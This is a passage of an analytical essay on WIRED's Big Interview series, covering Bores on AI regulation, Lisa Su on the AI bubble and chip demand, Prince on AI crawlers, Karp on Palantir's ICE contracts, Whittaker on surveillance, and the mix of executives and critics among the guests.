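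An advantage of Bores's approach is that a duty to publish risk assessments still applies when a customer wants the model sooner. But a legislator needs other people's consent at every stage. The governor rewrote his bill, the president set up a task force to attack laws like it, and when Bores ran for Congress, much of his support came from groups tied to a company he wanted to regulate. He was still optimistic after his defeat. In September he told Gioino (2026), in *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*, that AI policy was wide open within the Democratic Party: "Even the questions that are being asked are up for grabs."

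## Lisa Su and others on the power of the AI industry

The companies and investors who fought over Bores could afford it because so much money was going into AI. Much of that money buys chips, and AMD, where Lisa Su is chief executive, receives some of the largest orders. Lauren Goode interviewed Su for an article in 2025 and again on stage that December. The stage conversation made news because Su, asked whether AI was a bubble, answered, "emphatically, from my perspective, no."

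### Whether AI is a bubble

An AI bubble would mean that investment in AI has exceeded the returns it can earn. Su thought worries about one were "somewhat overstated", according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD CEO Lisa Su 'emphatically' rejects talk of an AI bubble*. She argued that AI is still in its infancy and that each generation of models demands more of the hardware, so AMD needs to have better chips ready. In PC Gamer's *AMD's Lisa Su doesn't believe there's an AI bubble*, she says what keeps her up at night is how to innovate faster.

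Su knows things about demand that outsiders have to guess at, because big customers plan their purchases with her company years ahead. OpenAI had agreed to install six gigawatts of AMD's AI chips, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026. (The industry measures such orders by the electricity the chips will use, and a gigawatt is roughly what a large nuclear reactor produces.)

But Su had good reason to say no even if she had doubts, because a chief executive who announces that her customers are overspending can expect her own share price to fall. Her answer is therefore weak evidence, and her customers' orders are better.

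Even the OpenAI order may overstate demand for AMD's chips. The deal gave OpenAI an option to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a penny each as it installs the chips. At about $215 a share, the price PC Gamer reported in December 2025, the full 160 million shares were worth about $34 billion. AMD said the arrangement aligned the two companies' long-term incentives. It also works as a large rebate, so we can't tell how many chips OpenAI would have ordered without it. Nvidia had also announced a $100 billion investment in OpenAI, which buys its chips.

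Su's reasons also don't quite address whether AI is a bubble, because demand for chips can last while the people paying for them lose money. The internet was also in its infancy at the time of the dot-com crash, and PC Gamer pointed out that people kept using it afterward, although many who had bet on it never saw a return.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had said that "someone is going to lose a phenomenal amount of money". The head of JP Morgan expected the bubble to burst, and Pat Gelsinger, formerly of Intel, said that "of course" there was one. Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against American housing before the 2008 crash, had bet $1 billion against Nvidia and Palantir. He makes money if their share prices fall, so he is no more neutral than Su. Altman's remark is more striking because his company depends on investors' enthusiasm, though he may have expected others to lose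 the money.

Evidence about returns was more limited. Outlook Respawn's *AMD CEO Lisa Su Rejects AI Bubble Theory Amidst Industry Concerns* (2025) cited a case study suggesting that many companies with high AI-related valuations hadn't yet performed well enough to match them. One would expect this gap in a bubble, but also in the early years of a technology that later becomes profitable.

Part of the dispute is over what counts as a bubble. Arvind Krishna, who runs IBM, thought that perhaps two or three companies in ten would get what they wanted from AI and the rest would lose money. PC Gamer listed him among those who deny there is a bubble, while Outlook Respawn put him with those raising concerns. His view fits Su's quite well, since a chipmaker earns money from the companies that lose as well as those that succeed, as long as they keep ordering.

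### China, and AI spending a year later

Su's forecast also depended on what governments allowed. The US government stopped sales of AMD's MI308 chip to China in April 2025, and AMD told investors this could cost it up to $800 million in unsold stock and purchase commitments. The government later let chipmakers apply for licences, and AMD confirmed it was ready to pay a 15% tax on MI308 shipments to China.

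This was an easy choice for AMD, because keeping $85 of every $100 is better than writing off the chips. The tax's benefit to American security is less clear, since the Chinese customer receives the same chip either way. By November 2026, the administration was tightening the rules again and had moved to stop Chinese companies from renting AI chips, as WIRED discussed on its podcast.

Demand kept growing, as Su predicted. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centers. That revenue shows that companies were still spending heavily on AI, but not whether they were earning the money back.

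Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, at a reported valuation of $1.5 trillion, should help answer that second question. A listed company has to publish regular accounts, so outsiders can check whether one of the largest users of AI chips makes more than it spends. WIRED's reporters called the sale a test for the whole American economy. Many people were nervous about the result. WNYC's *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash* includes economic collapse among the fears people discussed constantly in 2026.

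Chips also need buildings and power. In the November elections, voters chose restrictions in 39 of 40 ballot measures on data centers, by WIRED's count. A company that can't build a data center has no use for another gigawatt of chips. Su didn't address that possibility when she explained her confidence.

### Matthew Prince on who pays for the web

AI companies need text as well as chips, and they collect much of it from websites using bots, programs that visit pages and copy them. Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said at the December event that his company had blocked 416 billion requests from AI bots since 1 July 2025, according to Search Engine Land's *Cloudflare*. That is about 2.7 billion a day. Because the figure includes repeated requests for the same page, it is a better measure of how often AI bots try to copy pages than of how much text publishers would otherwise have lost.

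Prince said that websites have always made content to attract visitors, then made money from those visitors by selling goods, subscriptions or advertising. AI breaks this arrangement when people read its summary and never visit the site. The publisher still pays for the article but has no visitor to make money from. Prince didn't know what would replace the old model, but told WIRED that he spent "almost every waking hour" thinking about it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare says it has fended off 416 billion AI bot scrape requests*.

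Prince's own remedy is to block AI bots by default unless the company behind them pays. A newspaper that blocks them alone has little bargaining power, because an AI company can find a similar article elsewhere. If thousands of sites block them together, substitutes become scarce and AI companies have more reason to pay. Prince expects "creative, original human thought" to become more valuable as AI companies look for better training data. Models trained on the output of other models tend to get worse, so the companies have a reason to want human writing. This should help publishers with original material more than those whose articles resemble everyone else's.

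Google is the weak point in the plan. "Google is the problem here," Prince said, as quoted in HotHardware's *Cloudflare CEO Slams Google After Thwarting 416 Billion AI Bots*. By Cloudflare's analysis, Google sees 3.2 times as many web pages as OpenAI and 4.8 times as many as Anthropic or Meta. Prince said this is because Google uses one crawler (its page-copying bot) for both search and AI, so a site that blocks it also disappears from search results. Few publishers can do without search traffic. And if Google can read for free what its rivals must buy, those rivals will be reluctant to pay much. Prince wants Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI.

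Prince acknowledged his own interest, saying that a web where businesses of every size can flourish is "the best thing for our business", because it gives Cloudflare more sites to protect. Cloudflare would also control the point where AI companies pay for access, so publishers who follow Prince's advice become less dependent on AI companies but more dependent on Cloudflare. The company is already powerful. It had 79.9% of the market for content delivery networks in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware, and in November 2025 a single misconfigured file at Cloudflare knocked out a large part of the web.

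WIRED also has a stake in this, because its publisher, Condé Nast, loses income when readers settle for a summary. WIRED's article about the 416 billion requests was for subscribers only. Nobody from Google was there to reply when Prince told WIRED that publishers deserve payment. Google might have said that its search engine sends publishers visitors for free, or that search and AI answers have become one product. Those arguments may not be good enough, but an interviewer whose employer agrees with the guest has less reason to raise them.

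### Alex Karp on Palantir's government work

Levy's interview with Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, appeared on 10 November 2025. Its WIRED address ends in "palantir-big-interview", according to CheeLinks' link index *Palantir Technologies 2025, part two*. Palantir's software combines and analyses large amounts of data. Karp defended the company's contracts with the Israeli government and with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that carries out deportations, according to WIRED's *In Alex Karp’s World, Palantir Is the Underdog* (2025).

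In Trump's first term, Palantir refused to work directly with ICE's deportation arm because of the risk to human rights. It reversed course in April 2025, accepting a $30 million contract for Immigration OS, a system to help ICE choose and find people to deport (*How Palantir shifted course to play key role in ICE deportations*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). A renewal in September raised the total to about $60 million, roughly 2% of Palantir's 2024 revenue. Palantir told its staff that the national conversation about immigration had shifted. Thirteen former employees accused its leaders of helping to normalise authoritarianism.

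Karp told WIRED he had previously "pulled things" that he believed customers were using in violation of Palantir's code of conduct. He denied that this was true of the immigration software. He said whether he should look harder at how Americans were using his products was "exactly the right question," and that he had looked and would keep looking.

It is hard to know how much protection this offers, because Karp was measuring his products against a code that Palantir could loosen whenever it liked. The company had rewritten the code in March 2025, a month before it won the ICE contract. The old version promised not to stigmatise people for characteristics including race, national origin and citizenship. The new one promises to avoid unfair action based on legally protected characteristics. A person familiar with the change told reporters that it was a response to Trump's orders on diversity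 and had nothing to do with ICE.

Palantir had also told Amnesty International in July that it was "not an oversight authority" with the job of questioning the executive branch. This doesn't strictly contradict Karp, since a supplier can enforce its own terms without judging government policy. But outsiders can't check whether Palantir enforces its terms. Palantir and ICE won't disclose how many people the system tracks, where the data comes from or what prevents mistaken identity.

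Karp gives many interviews, and Semafor's *Is Alex Karp for real?* noted that in most of them the interviewer asks about Israel, ICE and his politics, and Karp delivers a forceful monologue. His claim to have "pulled things" is more useful than a monologue because another reporter can ask which customer he meant, and when.

The same issue arises in Palantir's military work. Karp told Fortune (2026) that "it's our stack that runs the LLMs", meaning that the Defense Department used Claude mainly through Palantir's software. At the time, Anthropic and the department were feuding over military use of the model. If Palantir doesn't see itself as an overseer, Anthropic can't count on it to notice when an official uses Claude in ways Anthropic forbids.

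### Meredith Whittaker on surveillance

Drummond interviewed Meredith Whittaker for the podcast in September 2025. Whittaker is president of the foundation behind Signal, an app that encrypts messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. Trump's cabinet officials had used Signal for a sensitive group chat and mistakenly added a journalist. In *How Signal’s Meredith Whittaker Remembers SignalGate*, the blogger Muffett reproduces WIRED's introduction and its headline, which quotes Whittaker's reaction, "No fucking way". According to the introduction, she and Drummond also discussed the path of AI and the industry's relationship with politics.

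According to the episode's title, as listed in WIRED's *BIG INTV* (2025), Whittaker considers AI "just a branding term". She told TIME that a handful of companies had gathered the unpaid work of hundreds of millions of people and could now "launder that as 'intelligence'". She may therefore mean that the name hides whose work the product contains.

Prince objects to the same copying, but payment would satisfy him. Payment might not address Whittaker's complaint, which is about the concentration of power. If only the richest companies could afford licences, a market in web content might even strengthen them.

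Whittaker's concern about surveillance has grown more specific as AI agents have spread. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’* reported her argument that agents needing access to messages, calendars and credit cards amount to surveillance infrastructure. Encryption protects a message as it travels between two phones, but an agent that reads the screen or the app gets the message after the phone has decrypted it. People may reasonably accept this for convenience, but if one member of a group chat lets an agent in, it can read what everyone else wrote too.

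Whittaker has an interest in this argument because worries about privacy bring people to Signal, but she probably has a smaller financial stake in it than Su or Karp. She told Drummond why she thinks it's important that she earns less than her engineers.

### Executives and critics among the guests

The series has featured more of the industry's executives than its critics. Of ten installments from 2025 and 2026 that dealt with AI, seven were with executives: Hassabis, Amodei, Prince, Karp, von Ahn and, twice, Su. Two were with people who want to restrain the industry, Whittaker and Bores, and the other was with the physician Eric Topol. The line-up that GarysGuide advertised for the 2024 stage event also had several founders and executives, including the entrepreneurs Mark Cuban and Kimbal Musk, and no obvious critic of AI.

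The sample of ten is small and probably exaggerates the imbalance. Other outlets are more likely to report what a chief executive thinks about a bubble than what a campaigner thinks about privacy, so interviews with critics are easier to miss. The split is also rough, since Prince runs a technology company but attacked Google by name.

The two critics, Whittaker and Bores, were both podcast guests, while every executive except von Ahn had a printed article or a place on the stage. Besides the politicians Asato and Mamdani, the Tuesday guests around the November 2026 elections were Mary Anne Franks, who campaigns against online abuse, and Louis Rossmann, who wants people to have the right to repair their own devices. WIRED's descriptions of these episodes don't use the Big Interview name. If these episodes count, there would be seven installments with executives and four with critics, including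 Asato and Mamdani, who both talked about AI.

Drummond told Status that the technology industry is "stunningly, world-bendingly powerful". That is a good reason to question its executives often, since they make the decisions. But Whittaker could have challenged Karp about surveillance, and Burry could have asked Su who would pay for the chips.
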